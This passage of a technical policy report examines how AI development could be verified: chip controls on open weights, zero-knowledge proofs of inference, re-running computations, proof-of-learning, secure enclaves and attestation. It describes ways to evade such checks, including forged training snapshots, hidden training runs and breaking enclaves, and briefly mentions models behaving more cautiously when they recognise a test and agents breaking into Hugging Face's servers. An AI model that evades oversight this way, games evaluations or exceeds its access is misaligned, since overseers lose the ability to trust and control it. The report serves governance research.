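Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting the release of model weights is the wrong response. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI uses. For most other countries, downloading someone else's model is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. If the models become unavailable, Gomes expects users to turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can see what they are doing.

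He also argues that restricting access to weights doesn't address the main weakness, because fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from hosted models as well as open ones. He proposes letting the weights circulate and controlling the chips that run them. Chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, whereas weights are easy to copy, like the encryption software whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s.

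A company that lets customers fine-tune a model it hosts keeps controls that a developer gives up by publishing its weights. The company can inspect customers' training data, test the altered model and keep running its classifiers around it. Some customers will disguise their data well enough to get through, but the company can still cut them off afterwards.

The evidence that restriction drives users underground is also indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The smugglers were evading controls on chips and the survey concerned workplace rules, so neither shows what happens when a developer keeps its weights private. The smuggling case also counts at least as much against a policy that relies on chips.

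Gomes proposes three initial rules for the chips. Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set amount of computing. The most capable models could run only in registered installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies. Chips would also check in periodically with an overseeing authority or lose some of their capabilities.

Gomes criticises European regulation because removing a safeguard takes too little computing to reach any legal threshold, but his own record-keeping rule also has a threshold and would miss the same problem. The most compute-intensive recovery that Maiwald and colleagues measured took about 400,000 times less computing than the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act. To catch it, a chip would have to report any job that kept a single H100 busy for 20 hours, which would include an enormous amount of ordinary work. Removing a refusal with ten examples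 takes much less computing than that.

The rule against copying would be stronger, but it presumably needs weights that decrypt only on approved chips. Such weights might suit a client who wants to run a model privately, but the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. The rule also would not cover weights that are already public.

All of this requires chips with built-in controls. Gomes acknowledges that older data-centre chips would go on working for years without them, and his own evidence includes popular programs that run compressed models on home computers. He compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, in which governments regulated new production and tolerated the old stock for a while. The comparison works only for some dangers. Damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount released, so cutting new production steadily reduced the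 harm, whereas one person needs only one uncontrolled server to run an unguarded model. Partial coverage would help more against an operation that needs thousands of chips, since the operator would have trouble finding enough old ones. Gomes compares chip controls to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop every burglar, and that seems fair for large operations.

### Release decisions, liability and preparation

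The alternative is to accept that nobody can control a published model, and to focus on what happens before release and on limiting the damage afterwards. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also reject a simple choice between open and closed models, while stressing that nobody can recall a model after release. That makes the decision to publish unusually important. In a staged release, a developer first offers the model on its own servers, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later or not at all. Meanwhile, it can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and check what the model then produces.

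Staged release requires no new chips, but it depends on each developer's willingness, and a company that delays its own model cannot delay a competitor's. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing hacking risks reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026.

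The law can put some pressure on less careful companies. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a company that sells a defective AI system, or substantially modifies one and puts it on the market, can be liable for the harm even if it was not at fault. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. As Gomes notes, liability gives commercial firms a reason to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. It might persuade a cloud company to stop offering a model with its safeguards removed, but it would matter little to a criminal running the same model privately, who already risks more serious legal penalties.

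AISI puts more weight on preparation. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws in their software before open models of similar ability arrive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve basic security and use AI in their defence. Repairing a flaw protects against every copy of a model that might exploit it, whether the copy is published or stolen, and whatever chip it runs on. But the four to seven months before open models catch up may be too short for an organisation that updates its systems once a year.

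## Verification by mathematical proof and by re-running the computation

A company may tell its customers that a particular model wrote their answers, or tell a regulator that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. Because the company owns the machines, it can falsify ordinary logs. A chip that signs its own reports is one way to address this. The strongest software alternatives are to require a mathematical proof that the computation was done as claimed, or to repeat part of it on a machine that the checker trusts. These methods test whether a claim is true but don't restrict what a model does, so a model could write instructions for a nerve agent and the proof that it wrote them would still be valid.

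### Proving which model gave an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs verify a computation while keeping the data behind it private. For a chatbot, those data are the model's weights. Ammann and Dalrymple called the computational overhead of these proofs egregious.

The provider first commits to the weights. In one common method, it hashes them in blocks, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one short fingerprint, c, remains. It then publishes c. After that, it cannot change a weight without changing c.

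Next, the provider runs the model on the customer's prompt, x, and gets an answer, y, keeping track of the intermediate results. It then computes a proof, π, of the statement

there are weights W that match c, and F(W, x) = y

where F is the exact calculation that the model performs. Finally, the customer feeds c, x, y and π into a checking program, which accepts or rejects the proof. The customer never sees W and does not repeat the calculation.

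*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes techniques that let a short proof cover billions of multiplications. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck verifies the claimed total of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round the checker picks a random number, the prover answers with a simple polynomial, and the remaining problem halves in size. A billion terms need only about 30 rounds, and a prover who started with a false total would almost certainly fail. Some steps, such as exponentials, are hard to write as sums of products. For these, the prover and checker agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that every pair the model used is in the table.

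The guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions, so the customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker. This is the main advantage for anyone who doubts that a chip can keep its secrets from its owner.

### What a proof costs

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. AI chips get much of their speed from approximate arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas a proof needs exact arithmetic, usually on longer numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues cite a system that allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total to prove one step of light fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proving work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the system handles one layer at a time.

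Until recently, this overhead ruled out everyday use of proofs for large models. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

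Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic and several academic collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on the same Llama model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system for models of about 30 billion parameters. The table compares both with zkLLM and with VeriLoRA, which generates proofs of fine-tuning.

| System | Model | Proving speed on one chip | Slowdown against ordinary running | Hides the weights |
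|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 2.5 tokens a second | Not reported | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token | About 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | About 44 tokens a second | 41 to 50 times | No |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes per fine-tuning step | About 1,000 times | Yes |

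The slowdowns for FlashProve and Sable are not directly comparable. Anthropic measured FlashProve against widely used software running the model on eight H100 chips, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), while Solberg measured against Sable's own software on a single chip of another type.

A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Before the first request, the provider spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. The speed in the table comes from proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes.

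FlashProve and Sable also prove different things. Solberg, whose system is a rival, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also cannot check replies that involve random sampling, which chatbots commonly use to vary their wording. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point at which the model stopped. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. That doesn't matter for an open-weight model, but a company that keeps its weights secret could not use Sable in its present form.

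Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, rather than the version companies normally run, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds differently from one machine to the next. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed at 7% to 9% of positions. On two newer models, Sable's version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the loss of quality may be tolerable. But the proof would cover the model customers use only if the provider served them the whole-number version.

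At a slowdown of 72 to 94 times, a company that proved every answer would need roughly that many extra chips for each one it runs now. It could instead prove a random sample, provided it committed to all its answers before learning which ones the checker would pick. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to the chip time.

A method that needs less computation checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation behind a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the network. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. This method gives weaker assurance than a full proof because the checker examines only a small part of the calculation, and the provider has to disclose the weights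 along each chosen path.

Anthropic suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They already look practical for the narrower job of checking whether a company has replaced a model since it was evaluated. An outside evaluator could test the model, keep its fingerprint, and later demand proofs for a sample of public answers.

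### Running the same prompt again

A checker who has the model's weights can re-run the prompt and compare the answers instead of relying on a proof. The answers may differ even if the provider is honest and the model always picks its most likely next token.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and must add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add far more numbers, in an order that depends on the chip and on how many customers it is serving at once. *TOPLOC* (2025) lists other causes, including different software versions and different ways of splitting a model among several chips.

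A tiny difference in the computation can change one word of a model's output, and the model then generates every later word from a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment that ran models in 12 hardware and software configurations. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' answers diverged on almost every problem, usually within about the first 100 tokens.

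Engineers can force the machines to add in a fixed order. One such method slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and gives repeatable results only on the same type of chip. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a less rigid method, in which the model generates text quickly and a second pass, which adds in a fixed order, checks the text and rolls back any mismatch. Newer software called ReproFuse makes the most important calculations identical to the last bit across different chip designs, which would help a checker whose chips differ from the provider's.

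The alternative is to tolerate small differences. The checker feeds the provider's answer back into the model one token at a time and compares the internal numbers at each position, so that an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. In TOPLOC, the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of those numbers for the comparison. *DiFR* (2025) presents a similar check. An abstract listed by MATS, a research training programme, reports that this check could recognise a model compressed to 4 bits from two tokens of output, ranking the compressed output as more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time.

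That is an impressive result for detecting a provider who secretly serves a cheaper version of the model, which is probably the most common temptation. But compressing a model to 4 bits changes almost every number in it, and a provider who had only retrained the model slightly might stay within the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance would raise more false alarms against honest companies.

Re-running takes much less computation than proving, since checking an answer by re-running takes about as much computation as producing it. But the checker needs the model's weights. A company can give them to its own security team, but it will hesitate to give them to a regulator, especially a foreign one.

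### Snapshots of a training run

Similar checks are possible for training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes a way for a developer to show that it did the work of training a model. The developer saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order in which the model saw the data. A checker picks two neighbouring snapshots, W₀ and W₁, and repeats the recorded training steps from W₀ to get W₁′. Rounding makes W₁′ differ slightly from W₁, so the checker accepts the segment if the distance between them is below a limit, δ.

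A forger can exploit that allowance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes an attack in which the forger invents a chain of snapshots, each within δ of the next, and alters the training data so that it barely changes the weights. When the checker repeats a segment, the weights therefore end up close enough to the next snapshot to pass, even though nobody did the training.

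*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which Yonadav Shavit co-wrote, measures the error differently. It compares the error with how far the weights moved during the segment, roughly

error = ‖W₁′ − W₁‖ ÷ ‖W₁ − W₀‖

In the forged chain, W₁′ is almost the same as W₀, so the error is about 1, or 100%, however close together the snapshots are. That seems to defeat this trick, though forgers may find others. In this scheme, the developer hands over a training transcript of the snapshots, the data sequence and the settings. The checker runs tests that need little compute on every segment, then re-runs the suspicious segments in full.

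Repeating the whole run would double its cost, so the checker repeats a random sample. If a share f of the segments is false, each random check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest one. The probability that n checks find at least one false segment is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.05 and n = 60, P is about 0.95. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 60 checks repeat 6% of the training if the transcript has 1,000 segments and 0.6% if it has 10,000. But finer segments require more storage. One snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 snapshots would fill about 8 petabytes.

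The developer must give the checker a fingerprint of every snapshot before the checker chooses which segments to sample. Otherwise the developer could correct only the chosen segments and leave the rest false.

Random sampling catches large falsifications more reliably than small ones. If 1% of the segments are false, 60 checks find one about 45% of the time, and reaching 95% would take roughly 300 checks. A developer that claimed to have used half as much computing as it really did would have to falsify a great deal, so detection would be likely. But a developer that slipped a small amount of forbidden data into one segment out of 10,000 would escape 60 random checks more than 99% of the time. These figures also assume that every check on a false segment detects it. If the tolerance lets half of the false segments pass, 60 checks detect falsification of 5% of the segments about 78% of the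 time instead of 95%.

Whoever re-runs the segments needs the weights and the training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit therefore proposed re-running them on a neutral cluster that both parties trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly proposes a data centre that rival states verify together and that can run confidential computations. Either facility would still contain chips that somebody has to trust, but the parties could concentrate on inspecting one building instead of every machine in each other's countries.

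### Proving facts about training

A zero-knowledge proof would not require showing anyone the weights, but proving an entire training run this way is far from practical. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an estimate that doing so would multiply the cost of the run by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

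*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving the finished model's score on a test. The auditor and the developer agree on a type of test, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the questions only after that, so the developer cannot prepare the model for them specifically. Proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds with a 512-token text, however long the training had lasted. The proof cannot show how much computing the training used or what data went into it, so it would not help enforce a threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP.

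Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving randomly sampled steps of the training. Before the run, the developer would publish fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and the model's design. At every step, it would also publish fingerprints of selected intermediate results. The auditor would then name a step, and the developer would repeat it and prove that the results match. Unlike the proofs in FlashProve and Sable, this proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed.

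They estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a large run, mostly because the chips would have to perform additions in a fixed order. The estimate excludes the cost of the proofs and is a forecast for a system that doesn't exist yet, based partly on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their network for each token, and both are now common in leading models. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, although it is one of those that treaties would need most.

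### Runs that nobody declared

All of these methods start from someone's claim about a computation. A developer can hand over an accurate transcript of one training run while training another model on different chips, and a checker can't detect the second run from that transcript. Sampling more segments at random won't help, because the transcript contains no segments of the hidden run.

To rule out a hidden run, the checker needs an account of all the chips that could have carried it out and what each was doing. Transcripts can provide part of that account. Suppose a developer says that a declared run occupied 10,000 chips for 30 days, but the checker times a few repeated segments on the same type of chip and estimates that the run should have taken 20. At a third of an H100's top speed, the chips could have done about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work in the remaining ten days. Four months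 of such gaps would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as broken equipment, but the checker would know to ask about the gap.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit's own proposal for international rules, relies on the chips for this account. Firmware on each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, and the owner is not supposed to be able to alter the log. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match each fingerprint to a declared transcript. By the same sampling calculation as before, if one chip in 20 took part in a hidden run and logged it, a random sample of 60 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The scheme also needs a register that tracks chips from the factory, because inspectors cannot sample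 a chip they don't know about.

This well-known scheme for re-running training still depends on hardware anchoring. Re-running shows that a transcript is genuine, and the firmware provides evidence that the transcripts are complete. If the owner could replace the firmware, the log would be no more trustworthy than any other record the owner keeps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who take the mathematical approach, face the same problem. They warn that a developer who produces all the fingerprints could invent a consistent set for a computation that never happened. They propose putting an independent device on the network cables between servers. They prefer this to special chips, which they think would take six to ten years to develop and would leave every country dependent on a handful of manufacturers. The device is simpler than a new AI chip, but it is still hardware that the developer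 must not be able to tamper with, and it can monitor only the servers it connects.

Another proposal would work with existing chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, mentions work by Mauricio Baker of RAND on using a chip's memory as evidence. In a test of this kind, the checker has the chip fill its memory with random data, then sends queries about the data with a short time limit. If the chip responds correctly and on time, it has little memory left for a secret model. This could show that a known chip is idle, or that it has space only for its declared work, but the checker would still have to find the chip.

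Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume, pessimistically, that developers will learn to spread a training run across many sites with little loss of efficiency. States would then have to account for the chips in small data centres as well as those in the enormous ones that satellites can easily find.

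## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Proving mathematically that a model produced a given answer still takes dozens of times as much computing as producing it, and re-running the computation means giving the checker the model's weights. A secure enclave can avoid both problems. The work runs in an isolated part of the machine that the owner is not meant to be able to read, and the hardware signs a report of which software it loaded there. Remote attestation is the process of producing this report so that a distant party can check it. The slowdown is often only a few percent. But the checker has to trust the companies that designed the chips, and the method fails if the owner can break into the chips.

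### From the factory key to the signed report

Nvidia calls its version confidential computing. It first appeared in the Hopper generation of data-centre chips, which includes the H100, and continues in the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host machine never have access to that key.

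When the chip powers on, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it, much as a phone checks its operating system. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.

A valid signature doesn't show which version of the firmware is running, and an old version with a known security hole still has one. So the chip also measures its firmware, which means recording a fingerprint of each piece as it loads. A common way to combine the fingerprints is

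M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(code))

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings together. Changing one piece, or loading the pieces in a different order, gives a different final value of M, so one short number can identify everything the chip loaded.

Next, the chip sets up an encrypted channel with its driver, the program on the server's main processor that sends it work. The two agree on a fresh key by exchanging messages that don't reveal it to an eavesdropper. Each message they then send has a tag that reveals tampering, and both ends count the messages so they can reject an old one that somebody recorded and sent again. The chip also disables its debugging port and the counters that measure its activity, since patterns of activity can reveal what a program is doing.

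Accounts differ on whether the chip's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights as encrypted there. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that access checks protect the memory but do not encrypt it. Their account is probably more accurate because they rely on a separate study of the chip's architecture. If so, anyone who physically tapped the memory could read the weights.

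Finally, the verifier sends the chip a random number, r. The chip puts r in a report with its identity, its settings and M, and signs the report with its private key, *sk*:

σ = Sign(*sk*, H(identity, settings, M, r))

The verifier checks the signature and compares M with a list of approved values. Nvidia offers an online service that does this. The verifier also checks that r is the number it just sent, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report. The settings matter because the chip has a developer mode in which the encryption stays on but the activity counters work again. A cautious verifier would reject a report from a chip in that mode.

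### The host processor's enclave

An AI chip can't run a chatbot alone. The server's main processor, called the host, loads the weights, receives the prompts and sends the chip its work. An owner who could read the host's memory could copy the weights from there, no matter how well the AI chip protected its own memory. Nvidia's feature therefore requires a host processor with its own enclave, either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization. Both protect a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the owner's software never holds.

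The host processor signs a report on the software that was in the virtual machine at launch, and the verifier checks it together with the AI chip's report. The scheme therefore relies on two manufacturers, and a flaw in either one's product can expose the weights.

Because the AI chip can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, the driver encrypts data under the key it shares with the chip and puts the result in an ordinary area of memory. The chip fetches the data from there and decrypts it. These extra steps cause much of the slowdown.

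### Weights that only approved machines can read

With these parts, a developer can give a client a model that the client can run but cannot easily copy. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a server called a key broker. The client stores the encrypted file on its own machine, but the file is useless without the key.

When the client starts the model, software in the enclave creates a new pair of keys and puts the public one in the attestation report. The broker checks the report and, if the hardware and software are on its approved list, uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, then sends the encrypted key. Only the enclave holds the matching private key, so the client can pass the message along but can't decrypt it. If the report did not include the public key, the client could obtain a genuine report from an approved machine, send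 its own public key with it, and receive the key to the weights.

The broker normally gives approval only at start-up; Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event. A developer who withdraws approval can therefore prevent a machine from starting again but can't stop it while it is running. For the developer to stop it sooner, the approved software would have to request a new key regularly, for example every day, and shut down if it didn't receive one. That would come close to Gomes's rule that the most capable models should run only in registered installations.

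Google uses Nvidia's enclaves to offer its Gemini models on customers' own premises. In its announcement, Nvidia promises that the customer's prompts stay private and that the model's owner can protect the model against unauthorised access. For companies that run their own machines, Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* provides a reference design with a key broker. According to Sina's report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), Nvidia added an option called Confidential Bare Metal in October 2026, which lets developers of leading models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds.

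Apple uses attestation mainly to protect the user. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple also publishes that software for outside researchers to inspect. The log matters because Apple designed the chips, owns the servers and wrote the software, so users would have little reason to trust a software fingerprint that only Apple could interpret.

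### How many chips an enclave can cover

Confidential computing on Hopper at first protected one AI chip at a time. A later mode gave all eight chips in a server to a single customer but left the traffic between the chips unencrypted. In 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still listed enclaves spanning many chips as an open question.

Blackwell encrypts the links between chips, so up to eight can share an enclave. Yin and Wang, of the confidential-computing company Phala, ran a pair of chips this way with 510 gigabytes a second passing between them. They also ran two isolated pairs at once on one server. But they found that the attestation evidence does not cover the software that sets the routes between the chips, and the server owner controls that software. The links are still encrypted, so it isn't clear how much a dishonest owner could gain.

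Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends the enclave to a whole cabinet of 72 AI chips and 36 host processors. Nvidia says the cabinet is in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the cabinet runs nearly as fast as it would without the enclave. The measurements below all come from Blackwell machines.

| Measured by | Job | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Running a model with 397 billion parameters | 1.0% to 7.5% less output |
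| Asad and Grunseid | Running a model with 229 billion parameters on four or eight chips | About 1.5% or 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a model with 8 billion parameters on one chip, unmodified software | 34% to 39% less output |
| Yin and Wang | Running four models on a busy server, default settings | 13% to 28% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight chips | Each step takes 11% to 13% longer |

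The results vary this much because the arithmetic itself barely slows down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays arise between the host and the AI chip. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to start a calculation took about 12 microseconds longer, and one program sent about 185 of them for every step of text it generated:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

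That accounts for nearly all of the measured increase, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds a step. Software that bundles many instructions into one avoids most of this delay. Changing one setting reduced the loss on one of Yin and Wang's models from about 21% to 9%. A company that sets up its software carefully can therefore probably expect a loss below 10%, although all of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology.

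Training is harder. The slowdown in Asad and Grunseid's training test rose to 24% when they used 8-bit numbers, because the arithmetic took less time and so encrypted traffic took up a larger share of each step. The test also used only one server. At the speed they measured, about 550 trillion operations a second per chip, eight chips would need roughly 72 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and even 72 chips would need eight years.

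A leading training run has to connect many servers, but Blackwell's confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that normally carry data between an AI chip's memory and the network, so the data have to go through the host processors instead. Yin and Wang found that, for a single program, the path between host and AI chip ran at about a fifth of its normal speed. Asad and Grunseid did not test jobs that span several servers, so their figures are weak evidence about a run on thousands of chips. Enclaves are much closer to covering the everyday use of large models than to covering their training.

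### Code identity and behaviour

A valid attestation report shows that genuine hardware loaded software with a particular fingerprint. The fingerprint is useful only if somebody has read the source code and confirmed that it produces that software. Otherwise the verifier knows the machine is running the approved program but not what the program does.

The AI chip's report covers its firmware, and the host's report covers the software present at launch, but neither covers model weights that a program loads later. To include those weights in the evidence, the program has to fingerprint them and add the result. The verifier can trust this result because the host's report identifies the program that computed it.

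Attestation doesn't show that a model will behave well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, an attestation report would have correctly shown that OpenAI's machines were running the models OpenAI had chosen. The report also doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the approved program. Nvidia's reference design doesn't cover such flaws, or the security of networks and storage outside the enclave.

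Enclaves can also make misuse harder to see. A cloud company can still see billing records and network traffic, but it loses some of the detailed signs that workload classifiers use. A government could require the customer to run an approved monitoring program inside the enclave. Attestation could show that the customer had loaded the program, but someone would still have to write one that recognises the misuse.

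### Proving that a model passed a safety test

Suppose a regulator wants proof that a company's model passed a test on biological weapons. The company won't hand over the weights, and the regulator won't reveal the questions in advance because the company could train the model on the answers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that enclaves could let auditors evaluate models without direct access to the weights. The same method can keep the questions secret from the company.

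The company and the regulator first agree on a test program that loads a model, asks it questions, grades the answers and outputs only a score. Both read the program's source code and compute its fingerprint. The company encrypts the weights, the regulator encrypts the questions, and each sets up a key broker that releases its key only to an enclave running that program. Once the program has both keys, it runs the test and signs the result with another key, which it created inside the enclave. The regulator can then check each part of the evidence.

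| Item | How the evidence covers it | What the regulator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip and host processor | Each signs a report on its firmware and settings | The manufacturers' keys and designs |
| Test program | The host's report includes its fingerprint | The people who read the source code |
| Weights | The program fingerprints them while loading | That the public gets the same weights |
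| Questions and pass mark | The program fingerprints them | That the questions cover the real danger |
| Grading method | The program's fingerprint covers it, or a separate one if another AI model grades | That the grades are right |
| Score | The program signs it with the regulator's random number | That nobody has extracted a key |

The company might run the test repeatedly and submit only the best score. The regulator can prevent this by releasing the key to the questions once per authorised attempt and recording each release. The program also has to delete the questions afterwards and keep the model's answers from revealing them.

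The model that passes a test may not be the one the public gets, so the servers that answer customers would need to attest to the tested model's fingerprint and to that of the surrounding software. OpenAI's checks after the Hugging Face breach showed that this software can greatly change how a model behaves, so testing the weights alone could be seriously misleading. If the company changed the model's instructions every week, it might need weekly tests, or at least a rule about which changes required a new one.

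The test is also only a sample of the model's behaviour. If the model gives a dangerous answer with probability p to each request of the kind tested, its chance of getting through n independent questions without one is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that gives dangerous answers to 1 in 10,000 requests of the kind being tested has about a 90% chance of giving none in a test of 1,000 requests. It would probably pass, yet it would give about 100 dangerous answers if the public made a million such requests. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way during the test as afterwards. If a model recognised the test and acted more cautiously, its score would still get the same valid signature.

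### Cloud tenants and hostile owners

Enclaves are already on the market, a large advantage over most other proposed hardware controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that some controls might need only new firmware or drivers that use chips' existing secure boot and enclaves. By contrast, Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip computing meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Commercial enclaves may already provide most of the hardware needed by a regulator who wants signed test results or a developer who wants to license a model to a hospital.

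Nvidia designed its enclaves for customers who rent machines from a cloud company and mostly fear prying software, a dishonest employee or another customer. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design should resist basic physical attacks, such as attaching a recording device to the server's connections, but they put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. A cloud company has a reputation to lose and usually little reason to attack its own servers, whereas a state that wanted a rival's weights could spend months attacking a single machine. Researchers have already extracted signing keys from host processors in attacks such as TEE.fail.

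The design also does not try to prevent attacks on availability. An owner can always cut the power or disconnect the network. A customer would notice the outage and complain, but a regulator who relied on the reports would stop receiving them and have to decide whether the owner was hiding something or had a broken server.

Confidential mode is also optional. An owner who does not want to attest to anything can leave it off and run any unencrypted model on the same chip. Enclaves are therefore useful for proving claims that someone wants to make. A company applying for permission to release a model has a reason to produce a valid report, as does a client who needs one to unlock the weights it has paid for, but someone conducting a secret training run has no such reason.

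How much a break-in matters depends on what the enclave protects. Ansari argues that hardware for governance should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, as in nuclear inspections. That standard could work for safety tests, because an inspector who found that a server had been tampered with could reject its results and order new tests. It works much less well for encrypted weights, because discovering the tampering a month later would not get the weights back.

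## Verifying where a chip is

An attestation report identifies a chip and the software it has loaded, but it doesn't show which country the chip is in. Location matters to the US government because it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces those rules, has had no reliable way to find out where a chip goes after it is sold.

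### How restricted chips reach China

Smugglers usually send the chips through a third country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. He said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

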